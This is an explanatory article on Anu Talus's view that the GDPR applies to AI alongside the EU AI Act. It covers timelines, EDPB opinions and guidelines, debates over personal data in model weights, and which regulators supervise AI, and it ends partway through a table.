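# Anu Talus on applying the GDPR alongside the EU AI Act

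## The two laws, their regulators and Anu Talus's role

Anu Talus, who heads Finland's data protection authority and chairs the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), holds that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies whenever artificial intelligence processes personal data. On this view, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 adds to the GDPR's duties without replacing any of them, so the authorities that enforce the two laws have to work together.

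The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, governs the processing of personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Processing covers almost anything an organisation can do with such data, from collecting it to deleting it. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data is the controller, and it is responsible for compliance. A controller needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent, a contract, or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh. It must collect no more data than its purpose requires, keep the data accurate and secure, and tell people what it does with them. Stricter rules cover special categories such as health, ethnicity and religion. Individuals can themselves exercise rights to see their data, have errors corrected, demand erasure in some cases, object to processing, and contest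 certain decisions made by a machine alone. The heaviest fines reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Act is closer to product safety law. It aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and most of its duties fall on providers, the companies that develop an AI system or model and put it on the market. Lighter duties fall on deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work. The rules depend on the risk of the use, whether or not personal data are involved. For example, an AI safety component in a lift can count as high-risk although it processes no personal data. The Act sorts AI roughly as follows.

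- It bans a short list of practices, among them social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work or in schools (with exceptions for medical and safety reasons).
- High-risk systems may go on the market, but their providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. A system enters this group either because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device (Annex I of the Act), or because it serves a listed purpose such as recruitment, education, credit scoring or policing (Annex III).
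- Providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots, must document their models, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy on copyright. The most powerful models carry further duties of testing and incident reporting.
- For chatbots and generated images, sound and text there are transparency duties, such as marking the output as artificial. Most other systems face little beyond a general duty on providers and deployers to support their staff's knowledge of AI.

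Both laws apply when an employer uses an AI tool to rank job applicants. Under the GDPR, the employer is a controller, so it needs a legal basis for reading the applications, must inform the applicants and must respond when one of them asks to see the data. Under the AI Act, the company that built the tool is the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer is a deployer with separate duties, such as having a competent person oversee the tool. The first part of Talus's argument concerns the legal relation between the two sets of duties.

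### When the AI Act applies

The two sets of duties apply on different schedules. The AI Act, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was to apply in stages over three years. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The European Commission later proposed a package to simplify EU digital law, the Digital Omnibus, and one half of it became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). That regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk deadline, and moved both dates back. The stated reason was that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

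| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans and the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; rules on the governing bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions, including transparency duties; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans; the marking duty for generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
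| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The new bans cover AI that produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks them if the system is meant to produce such material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Other high-risk systems on the market before their deadline are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly.

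As of December 2026, the AI Act's bans, rules for general-purpose models and transparency duties are in force. Its high-risk duties are not yet in force, and those for the ranking tool's provider are still a year away. The employer using the tool has had GDPR duties all along.

### Who enforces which law

Each member state has at least one data protection authority, an independent regulator that takes complaints, investigates, orders changes and imposes fines under the GDPR. Under the "one-stop shop" arrangement, when a company operates in several countries, the authority of the country where it has its main establishment takes the lead, and the others may object to its draft decision.

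If the authorities cannot agree, the matter goes to the EDPB (hereafter "the Board"), which can settle it with a binding decision. The Board consists of the heads of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). It also issues guidance on how to read the GDPR and advises the Commission on new laws. The EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, oversees the EU's own institutions under both laws, which includes checking that their use of AI complies with the AI Act. The office's website describes the EDPS as the Union's "independent data protection and AI authority".

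The AI Act divides enforcement differently. Each member state designates market surveillance authorities, which check most AI systems. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Since the 2026 amendments, it also has exclusive competence over AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's provider or another company in the same group, and over AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. For systems built on a provider's own model, there are exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The member states coordinate and advise the Commission through the European Artificial Intelligence Board, or AI Board, which cannot impose fines. It is separate from the EDPB, though the official texts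 call both "the Board".

If a company offers a chatbot that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises the company under the AI Act, and a national data protection authority, supported by the Board, supervises its use of personal data. A retailer that puts the chatbot on its website answers to its national market surveillance authority as a deployer and to its data protection authority as a controller. Four public bodies may therefore have an interest in one product, and people disagree about which should have the larger role in AI supervision.

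### Talus's two posts

According to the EDPB's *Biography Anu Talus, Chair European Data Protection Board*, Talus worked for over ten years as a senior adviser at the Finnish Ministry of Justice, represented the Finnish government in the GDPR negotiations in Brussels, and then led the national implementation. She was also seconded to the Commission as an expert in its unit for international data flows. Her University of Helsinki doctorate is about reconciling public access to official documents with the protection of personal data.

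She joined the Finnish authority as deputy commissioner in August 2019, according to the conference profile *Dr Anu Talus*, and has led it since autumn 2020. English sources translate her Finnish title, *tietosuojavaltuutettu*, as either Information Commissioner or Data Protection Ombudsman.

The Board's members elected Talus chair on 25 May 2023, with 19 of 27 votes, after two rounds. She succeeded Andrea Jelinek of Austria, the first chair. In the announcement, the EDPB's *Anu Talus elected new Chair of the European Data Protection Board* (2023), she said that new EU digital laws overlapped with the GDPR and that "grey areas are in no one's favour", a theme of her later statements on AI. Her present five-year term runs to May 2028 and is renewable once. The Board chooses its chair from among its own members, so her European post depends on her Finnish one. Talus remains in office. On 26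 November 2026 the Datenschutzkonferenz (2026), the conference of Germany's independent data protection authorities, reported on her visit to its meeting in Bad Herrenalb as chair of the Board.

Talus explained her plans for the post most fully to MLex, a news agency that covers regulation. *Anu Talus looks to blaze new trails for GDPR enforcement* (Swift, 2023) reports a long conversation with her on the sidelines of a privacy regulators' conference in Bermuda. Jelinek's task had been to get the one-stop shop running. Talus wanted to make enforcement more coherent and efficient across the member states, particularly in how authorities settle disputes with each other. She compared the work to cross-country skiing in untouched snow, which is harder than following a track but lets the skier choose the route.

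Norway's authority had temporarily banned Meta from targeting users with behavioural advertising without their consent. Shortly before the interview, the Board made the ban permanent and extended it across the EU, although the Irish authority, Meta's lead regulator, took a different view. Talus declined to treat the case as a test of her leadership. She welcomed the Commission's proposed law to speed up cross-border cases, which the authorities had asked for, but objected to a clause that would confine urgent decisions to a single country, saying it "would take the GDPR backwards". Swift adds that the Finnish authority under Talus had objected four times to draft decisions from Ireland.

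None of this was about AI, and the AI Act was not yet law, but it shows that her concern with regulators reaching different answers on the same facts predates the argument over AI. In 2023 those regulators were all data protection authorities. By the summer of 2026 the Board had made cooperation with the regulators of other digital laws the second main subject of its high-level meeting in Dublin, alongside cross-border enforcement, as Talus describes in *EDPB high level meeting in Dublin further deepens consistency and enforcement cooperation*.

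### How to read the record

Talus's statements on the two laws appear in press releases, interviews, articles and conference programmes, and some are better evidence of her views than others.

Most of the firm wording comes from press releases. The chair represents the Board but cannot commit it alone, because ordinary decisions need a simple majority of the members and binding decisions on disputes normally need two thirds. A quotation under the chair's name therefore expresses a position that the Board has adopted. For example, AZOP's *Joint Opinion on the European Commission's Proposal*, a notice from the Croatian data protection authority, records that a deputy chair, Zdravko Vukić, led part of the meeting that adopted the opinion on the AI half of the Digital Omnibus on 20 January 2026. The press release by the EDPB and EDPS (2026) the next day still quotes Talus. It also quotes Wiewiórowski,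 who, rather than Talus, made the remark about keeping the supervision of EU institutions independent of the AI Office. In a second joint release, from February 2026, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) printed two quotations containing the same request to the legislators in nearly identical words, which suggests common drafting more than two people expressing their own views.

Interviews are more personal. In the MLex conversation, Talus talks about her own goals and her habit of hearing different views before settling on one. Signed articles fall somewhere in between. Her account of the Dublin meeting, for example, mostly reports what the Board discussed or asked for.

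The record of Talus's speeches is thin. The EDPB's *Chair agenda* for 2024 lists a session on AI governance and ethics at the RSA Conference, a security industry event in San Francisco, but gives no text. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) profile *Anu Talus* lists a 2025 panel titled "Who is Regulating the AI Act?", but the title shows only the subject, not the answer. (The profile also mistakenly names the Swedish authority, IMY, as a former employer.) Martin and Ciappelli provide a transcript of their podcast interview with Talus in *Unpacking Data Privacy and AI Ethics at RSA Conference 2024*, but an AI tool made it, and they warn that it may contain errors.

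The main statements and appearances, in order of date, are these:

- 25 May 2023: statement on her election as chair.
- 10 November 2023: the MLex interview.
- 14 and 15 November 2023: closing keynote at a Future of Privacy Forum symposium in Brussels, then a public discussion at the IAPP's congress, both in the list of events headed EDPB's *IAPP Brussels Summit*.
- May 2024: the RSA Conference session and podcast interview.
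- 18 December 2024: quotation in the press release on the Board's opinion on AI models.
- 21 October 2025: presentation to a committee of the Finnish parliament, as head of the national authority (Talus (2025), in *Tietosuojavaltuutetun toimiston kuuleminen hallintovaliokunnassa*).
- November 2025: the panel on who regulates the AI Act, and a podcast interview with Bracy, in *EU enforcement and guidance*, which the IAPP released on 20 November.
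- 21 January 2026: quotation in the joint press release on the Digital Omnibus proposal for the AI Act.
- February 2026: quotation in the joint press release on the proposal for the GDPR and other laws.
- Summer 2026: signed article on the Board's Dublin meeting of 16 and 17 July.
- 24 to 26 November 2026: remarks to the German authorities in Bad Herrenalb.

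## Why the GDPR already applies to AI

Talus gave her fullest account of how the two laws fit together in the podcast interview with Martin and Ciappelli, shortly before the RSA Conference of May 2024. The EU institutions had agreed on the AI Act by then, but it was not yet in force. She argued that the GDPR covers the processing of personal data with any tool, because lawmakers wrote it in a "technologically neutral way". AI quite often processes such data, since some models depend on it entirely and many applications handle it when people use them. In her view, the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force and adds "another layer on top of it", so both laws apply "at the same time" whenever an AI system processes personal data.

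The conclusion is conditional, because Talus said "quite often" and not "always". As evidence that the GDPR already reached AI, she pointed out that data protection authorities had been dealing with AI cases under it before the AI Act existed. For her, one of the AI Act's main novelties was that it bans some uses outright. Careful risk assessment was already part of the GDPR. (A catchier version of the argument, that Europe already has an AI law in "the good old GDPR", comes from Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, and not from Talus.)

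The third premise depends on Article 2(7) of the AI Act, which provides that EU data protection law applies to personal data processed in connection with the Act, and that the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR, with two exceptions. The first is Article 59, which lets developers in a regulatory sandbox, a test scheme under official supervision, reuse personal data for certain projects in the public interest. The second concerns the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias. In the 2024 text, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, this exception was Article 10(5), which covered high-risk systems. The current wording, in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, refers to Article 4a instead. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the change as an extension of the legal basis for bias detection. The AI Act therefore alters what data protection law permits in these two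 areas, but the GDPR applies in full everywhere else. The European Commission's *Recital 10*, from the Act's preamble, adds that the Act is not meant to affect the powers of the data protection authorities.

People's rights over their own data come from the GDPR alone. The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, says that the AI Act, unlike the GDPR, does not set out to create rights for citizens, though the Act does give people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems.

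### The Board's opinion on AI models

The Board turned the general claim into rules in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, adopted on 17 December 2024. The Irish authority had requested it that September because the national authorities had no common position on AI models. Talus said in the press release, quoted in GRIP's *EDPB opinion on AI models and use of personal data*, that the Board wanted "to support responsible AI innovation". The opinion is addressed to the authorities, not companies. According to staff slides from the EDPB (2025), authorities must take "utmost account" of it in specific cases, and a binding decision may follow.

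The opinion first deals with anonymity. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer has much to gain from showing that its model is anonymous. A model designed to reproduce information about people in its training data, such as one fine-tuned to mimic a particular person's voice, cannot qualify. Any other model qualifies only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data went into the training:

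- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain the data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

Authorities must consider all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. A model open to the public may therefore need tougher testing than one that only a company's employees can access.

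The developer must prove its case. Authorities look at how it chose and filtered its sources, whether it used privacy-preserving training methods, and how well the model resisted known attacks. A successful test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. If the documentation does not show effective measures, an authority can find that the developer breached the GDPR's accountability duty.

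The opinion then turns to legitimate interest, the legal basis on which private developers most often rely. The developer must pass three steps.

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify, as can detecting fraud.
2. The processing must be necessary. It fails this step if the developer could achieve the same purpose with a model that involves no personal data.
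3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the developer's interest. Authorities weigh the kind and amount of data, the likely consequences, and what people could reasonably expect. A sentence in a privacy policy does not by itself create such an expectation.

A developer that would otherwise fail the third step can pass it by adding safeguards beyond its legal duties. For example, it can wait between collecting the data and training on them, so that people have time to object, or it can let people opt out without giving a reason.

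The last part of the opinion asks what happens if the developer had no legal basis for using the training data. The Board distinguishes three scenarios:

- The model retains personal data, and the company that trained it also uses it. Authorities decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful. If the company relies on legitimate interest for that use, the breach counts in the assessment.
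- The model retains personal data, and another company deploys it. Authorities ask whether that company made an appropriate check, for example whether the data came from a leak or whether a court or regulator had already found an infringement. The riskier the use, the more thorough the check should be.
- The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it. The GDPR then does not apply to the operation of the model, and the unlawful training does not affect later use. The GDPR does apply to any new personal data that users enter.

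In each scenario, authorities can still act against the original training by fining the developer or ordering it to erase part or all of the dataset, or the model itself. Without an erasure order, the third scenario favours developers that break the law and clean up afterwards, because they keep a usable model.

### The draft guidelines on web scraping

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) apply these rules to text, images and sound that private organisations collect from the internet. The EDPB adopted the guidelines as a draft on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October. They are not yet final, so the details may change.

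According to the draft, consent is rarely practical because scrapers have no contact with the people whose data they collect, and posting something publicly does not count as consent to scraping. The usual legal basis is therefore legitimate interest. In the draft's examples, a company cannot rely on this basis to collect voice recordings for a voice generator without extra protection against misuse. A company training a text model generally can, if it uses only freely accessible material that people have clearly made public themselves, respects copyright, limits memorisation and names its sources.

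Anyone who scrapes personal data must normally inform the people it concerns, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A developer that gathers 20 years of forum posts without names may publish a general notice instead, but one that collects two years of discussion from a closed group of 5,000 members, along with their names and email addresses, must write to each member.

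The draft is stricter than the opinion on robots.txt, the point Rijo (2026) chose for the headline of *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*. Robots.txt is a file that website owners use to mark pages as off limits to crawlers. The opinion listed respecting it among the possible extra safeguards. Under the draft, developers should respect it anyway to comply with data minimisation, the duty to collect no more than the purpose requires. Under the Board's rules, a measure that the law already requires does not count in the developer's favour in the balancing test.

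### Example: a CV-screening tool

Suppose a developer scrapes text from the web and trains a general-purpose language model on it. A software vendor uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applications, and an employer buys the tool.

A developer that collects data to train a model is a controller under the GDPR, even if it pays another firm to scrape on its instructions. It needs a legal basis, precise collection criteria and a public notice that names its sources as fully as possible. It should filter out data it does not need, such as location data, and avoid sites used mainly by children. The AI Act has little direct effect at this stage, because it generally exempts development work before a product reaches the market. But a developer that plans to sell its model in the EU will need a copyright policy, so it has to respect the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of text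 mining.

**Training.** Under the GDPR, the developer should remove sensitive data as soon as it identifies them, replace names with placeholders where it can, and limit how much the model memorises. If the vendor fine-tunes the model on old job applications, it needs its own legal basis and has to consider whether training is compatible with the purpose for which the applicants sent in their details. Under the AI Act, the developer must document the model and summarise the training content. From 2 December 2027, the vendor will have to examine its own training data for bias.

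At release, if the model retains personal data, the vendor must check whether the developer obtained that data lawfully, as in the opinion's second scenario. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself. Under the AI Act, the developer must give the vendor enough technical information to build on the model. Once the high-risk rules apply, the vendor must also sign a declaration that the tool complies with the Act and with EU data protection law. The EDPB says authorities may take this declaration into account but need not accept it as proof.

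**Use.** Besides the controller duties described earlier, the employer will probably have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to the applicants. The GDPR also restricts decisions made by a machine alone. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if someone else relies on it heavily. An employer that interviews only the top ten candidates on the list therefore cannot assume it is exempt from the rule because a manager makes the final choice. From December 2027, the AI Act will require the employer to have someone oversee the tool, to keep its logs, and to tell applicants that it is in use.

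### Do model weights contain personal data?

The second premise, that AI often processes personal data, is hard to dispute for collection, training and use. The dispute is about the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. A model breaks text into fragments called tokens and keeps only mathematical relations between them. When it produces a name and a fact about that person, it generates them rather than retrieving a record. The authority accepted that attackers can sometimes recover training data, but thought that doing so usually takes disproportionate effort. On this view, storing a model is not processing under the GDPR. People could exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but could not demand changes to the model. Unlawful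 training would not make it unlawful for another company to use the model.

The Board took a different view five months later. It agreed that models usually contain no records that anyone could isolate, but said that information can relate to a person even in encoded form and that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights. Its opinion cites studies in which researchers extracted training data from language models, including commercial ones. The Board therefore rejected any general answer and left authorities to examine each model.

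The two sides disagree mainly about how easily someone can get the data out, and less about how models work. That is an empirical question, and the answer differs between models and changes as attacks improve. The case for the Board's approach is therefore stronger than the case for a single rule covering all language models. The approach's practical weakness is that a developer can never show that it has tested against every attack. *GDPR & AI*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that the standard of proof is high and that there is too little legal certainty.

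The Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation, also from July 2026, may narrow the gap. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the guidelines accept that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with them. Applied to models, this could make the same weights personal data for the developer, which still has the training set, but not for a customer with limited access.

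Talus's argument does not depend on the outcome, because even on the Hamburg view the GDPR applies to scraping, training, prompts and outputs. The outcome does affect whether people can ask for their data to be erased from the model itself, and whether a deployer has to worry about how the developer trained it.

### Purpose limitation and data minimisation

Another objection is that the GDPR applies to AI but does not suit it. Purpose limitation requires a controller to collect personal data for specified purposes, but developers of general-purpose models cannot know how customers will use them. *GDPR & AI* argues that building such a model should count as a sufficient purpose. On data minimisation, it says that large datasets make models more accurate and less biased, and that filters remove useful material by mistake. In one case, a filter meant to catch an identifier also deleted numerical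 coordinates that the model needed to learn geometry.

The EDPB has partly met both points. Its draft guidelines on web scraping state that minimisation does not prohibit training on large volumes of data, only on personal data that the purpose does not require. If a developer has not yet decided how its model will be used, the draft recommends describing the aim of the development, such as whether it is commercial or scientific. This makes general-purpose training possible, but "commercial development" tells people very little about what will happen to their data. Other critics want tighter rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, titled its consultation response EPIC Comments to EDPB on Guidelines on Web Scraping for AI: Go Further.

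Sensitive data, which the GDPR calls special categories, are the harder problem because the GDPR prohibits processing them unless a specific exception applies. According to the Court of Justice, if someone collects sensitive and non-sensitive data together as a block, a single sensitive item can bring the whole dataset under the prohibition. Any large scrape of the web will contain such items.

The draft's solution comes from a 2019 judgment on search engines, *GC and Others*, in which the court held that the prohibition binds a search engine operator only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The Board thinks the same reasoning can cover sensitive data that a developer collects by accident, provided that the developer tries to keep them out, deletes what it finds and stops the model from revealing the rest. The analogy is imperfect because a search engine can remove a link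 when someone complains, whereas the Board concedes in the draft that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. They have to rely on output filters instead.

Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) makes a similar but broader criticism. It welcomes the Board's admissions that developers may not know what they have collected and cannot easily make a model unlearn it, but finds that the draft does not always adjust its requirements to match. The objection therefore gives some reason to change the GDPR, but the law still applies even when it is difficult to comply with. Legislators are considering how far to ease the rules for AI. In October 2026 the member states backed a change that the Austrian privacy group noyb, in its statement *AI* (2026), criticises as a set of "massive loopholes".

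### AI agents and private messages

Ireland's Data Protection Commission gave a current example on 4 December 2026 in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*. An AI agent carries out tasks for its user and may need access to the user's email, messages or health apps. Several large technology companies had planned to train their models on data that such tools extracted from private messages. After talks with the regulator, they promised not to.

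The regulator called such training "a serious intrusion" and said it does not comply with the GDPR. One concern is that a user may agree to connect an agent to an inbox, but the people who write to that user probably do not know the agent exists, and so cannot object. The regulator also told the companies not to train on health data and other special categories of data unless they comply fully with the GDPR. Some companies have made commitments on this as well, and the talks continue.

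The case supports Talus's argument because the regulator acted under the GDPR alone and did not need to decide which AI Act risk category an agent belongs to. It also rules out a whole source of training data, which goes further than the case-by-case language of the 2024 opinion. But the result so far is a set of promises, and the statement does not name the companies or set out the legal reasoning. No court has tested it. The statement deals mainly with training and leaves open how far an agent may read other people's messages to do its job.

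### Harms that involve no personal data

Some of the most serious risks of AI have nothing to do with personal data. A model might help someone make a weapon, or a control system might miscalculate the load on a power grid. The GDPR offers no protection in such cases. Some misinformation involves personal data, such as a fake video of a real politician, but an invented news story about a bank collapse may not. When Martin and Ciappelli asked Talus about deepfakes and misinformation, she said that only some of these scenarios would involve personal data and that she could not yet go into detail.

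This limits her argument but does not refute it, because she claims only that the GDPR applies where there are personal data. The AI Act covers some of the cases without personal data through its safety duties for high-risk systems and the most powerful models. In turn, the AI Act does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research, as the text in Eduverse shows, but a university that trains such a model on patient records must still comply with the GDPR. Talus's image of one layer on top of another is therefore a little misleading, because each law also applies in cases where the other does not.

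## Who should supervise AI, and how regulators should cooperate

Talus argues that data protection authorities should themselves enforce parts of the AI Act, and that whoever enforces the Act must cooperate with those authorities. A member state can reject the first claim but must still accept the second, because the GDPR remains in force alongside the Act and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to supervise the processing of personal data.

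### The case for data protection authorities

In spring 2024, EU member states were beginning to decide who would enforce the AI Act. On a panel in Washington, Talus argued that the Act builds on the GDPR and that data protection authorities have a head start because of their experience with the older law. TechTarget's *GDPR, EU AI Act will overlap as businesses face enforcement* quotes her as saying that many of them "have already enforced AI" because so many AI products process personal data. Italy's authority had temporarily banned ChatGPT the year before, and Ireland's had delayed Google's chatbot Bard because the regulator had too little information about data protection.

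In the podcast interview with Martin and Ciappelli, Talus added that the Board wanted to avoid "fragmented" enforcement. She said that where authorities' tasks overlap, the outcome should be the same whichever of them acts.

Experience is a stronger reason than consistency to choose data protection authorities. Having a single authority enforce both laws would prevent contradictory decisions within a country, but not between countries. The Board's binding decisions settle disputes about the GDPR, not the AI Act. If one country's market surveillance authority objects to another's measure against an AI system, the Commission decides.

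On 16 July 2024 the Board turned the argument into a formal statement. According to CNIL's *AI Act* (2024), a summary by the French data protection authority, it made four recommendations:

- Data protection authorities should be the market surveillance authorities for high-risk AI in law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes, including biometric systems used in these fields.
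- They should have the same role for other high-risk systems that may affect people's rights, particularly where the systems process personal data.
- They should be the single point of contact for the public and for other authorities.
- There should be clear procedures for cooperation among national authorities, and between the AI Office, the data protection authorities and the Board.

The second recommendation is the most ambitious, since it could cover recruitment, education and credit scoring.

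### What Article 74(8) requires

The first recommendation has a basis in the AI Act. For the fields it covers, Article 74(8), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires member states to designate either a data protection authority or another independent body. That body must meet the conditions of independence in the Law Enforcement Directive, the GDPR's counterpart for police and prosecutors, so an ordinary ministry department would not qualify. The rule requires independence because the state itself is usually the user of the AI in these fields.

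In other areas, the Act assigns supervision to other regulators. The authority that already supervises medical devices or lifts normally supervises the AI in them, and financial supervisors handle AI that banks use in their regulated services. The Act doesn't specify a kind of authority for the CV-screening tool described earlier, so a member state could choose its data protection authority, its labour inspectorate or a new agency.

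### How much experience do the authorities have?

Ireland's figures are the best test of the claim about experience, because its data protection authority is the lead regulator for many of the largest technology companies. The Data Protection Commission (2026) reports that it dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, including language models, facial recognition, age checks and agents, from companies such as Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that AI accounted for 25% of the authority's contacts with controllers, and that 79% of those contacts concerned generative AI.

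These numbers support Talus's point about the amount of experience, at least for Ireland, but are less useful for judging whether it is the right kind. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes most of this work as a voluntary "quasi-regulatory sandbox", separate from formal inquiries, in which companies discuss a product with the regulator before launch. Most of the contacts ended in recommendations.

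The issues raised were also GDPR issues. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that transparency came up in 72% of the supervision team's decisions, and that the legal basis for training was the other main concern. A market surveillance authority must also judge whether a system is accurate, robust and secure against attack. The companies the Irish authority names mostly sell consumer and business services, whereas Article 74(8) is about police, borders and courts. Talus told Martin and Ciappelli that authorities also gain AI experience under the Law Enforcement Directive, which answers this last point, but the Irish figures do not measure that work.

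### What the member states chose

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, and many were late. Their choices differ:

- Spain created a separate AI agency.
- Italy's AI law of 2025 gave the main roles to its digital and cybersecurity agencies, passing over the data protection authority that had banned ChatGPT.
- Denmark divided the work between its digital agency, its data protection authority and its court administration.
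- Finland spread it over several existing regulators, including Talus's own office.
- Ireland also gave its data protection authority a part. The Data Protection Commission's *What is the DPC’s role to regulate Artificial Intelligence?* explains that a further law is still to provide for supervision and enforcement powers.

The Board's wider recommendation has therefore had mixed success, and experience with AI cases did not determine Italy's choice of supervisor. In many countries, different bodies will apply the GDPR and the AI Act to the same product, which makes cooperation between them more important.

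### The letter to the AI Office

In August 2024, the AI Office wrote to Talus about the Board's July statement, at the request of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Talus (2024) replied to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, on 6 November in *Response to the letter on European Data Protection Board (EDPB) statement*. She wrote that there was a "strong entanglement" between the AI Act and data protection law, and made several practical proposals for cooperation.

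Talus invited Sioli to the Board's plenary meeting on 2 or 3 December to discuss cooperation and explain how the AI Office and the AI Board were being set up. She also invited the AI Office to a technical meeting on 21 November about the opinion on AI models, which the Board had to adopt by 23 December. In return, she offered to have the finished opinion presented to the AI Board in the first half of 2025. She said the Board had started work on guidelines about how the two laws fit together and would welcome a discussion with Sioli's team.

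As legal support, she cited the Commission decision establishing the AI Office, the AI Act's articles on the AI Board, and a GDPR article on consulting interested parties. The AI Act already allows the AI Board to invite other authorities to its meetings and to cooperate with other EU bodies, so Talus was asking the AI Office to use existing powers. Her only reminder about enforcement was that member states should take due account of Article 74(8). She did not repeat the European Data Protection Board's wider request for data protection authorities to supervise other high-risk systems.

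### From the task force to the 2026 amendments

The Board also tried to make its members' work more consistent. It had set up a task force in 2023 to coordinate their investigations of ChatGPT. In February 2025 it extended the task force's remit to AI enforcement in general and announced a quick response team for urgent matters. These measures help with disagreements between data protection authorities, but they do not include the regulators that enforce the AI Act.

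In January 2026 the EDPB and EDPS addressed that gap in their joint opinion on the Digital Omnibus proposal for the AI Act. In the press release, Talus called for cooperation between data protection authorities, the AI Office and market surveillance authorities. The Commission wanted to let the AI Office run an EU-wide regulatory sandbox. The EDPB and EDPS supported the idea, but advised directly involving data protection authorities in supervising any processing of personal data there. Two months later the EDPB held a conference on cooperation between the regulators of the EU's digital laws.

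The final regulation of July 2026 partly follows this advice. Its preamble states that data protection authorities should be "associated with the operation" of a sandbox that processes personal data and should help supervise that processing.

The amended Article 77 matters more in daily practice. It applies to authorities that protect fundamental rights, including data protection authorities, and to the high-risk uses in Annex III. Suppose a rejected applicant complains to a data protection authority about the CV-screening tool, but a different body is the market surveillance authority. Once the high-risk duties apply, the procedure will be as follows.

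1. The data protection authority asks the market surveillance authority for the vendor's documentation, if it needs this for its own task.
2. The market surveillance authority must provide it without undue delay, and must request it from the vendor or the employer if necessary.
3. If the documents do not show whether anyone has broken the law, the data protection authority can ask for a technical test of the tool. The market surveillance authority must organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the data protection authority closely.

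The two authorities also have a general duty to help each other and exchange information. The data protection authority keeps its GDPR powers, so it can still question the employer directly.

The arrangement is more complicated if the vendor also developed the underlying model, because the AI Office then supervises the vendor. Only market surveillance authorities have the right under this provision to ask the AI Office to look into a suspected infringement, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act. A data protection authority without that status would have to persuade a market surveillance authority to make the request, which is a practical argument for giving it the status.

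Under Article 75a, information that the AI Office collects with its investigative powers may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. It is unclear how this restriction fits with the duty in Article 77 to exchange information to enforce other EU laws. If the restriction prevails, a data protection authority might have to collect the same evidence from the company again.

### The joint guidelines

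The planned guidelines are meant to help companies understand how to satisfy both laws at once. When Talus wrote to Sioli, they were still the Board's own project, but by October 2025 they had become a joint one, according to the EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting*. The Board had just drafted its first joint guidelines with the Commission, on the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. It was now working with the AI Office on the AI Act.

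The expected date then moved several times:

| When | What officials or observers expected |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Guidelines in early 2026, followed by a public consultation |
| March 2026 | A draft "in the coming months", without waiting for the amendments to the two laws |
| June 2026 | A draft possibly soon, and a final version possibly by the end of the year |

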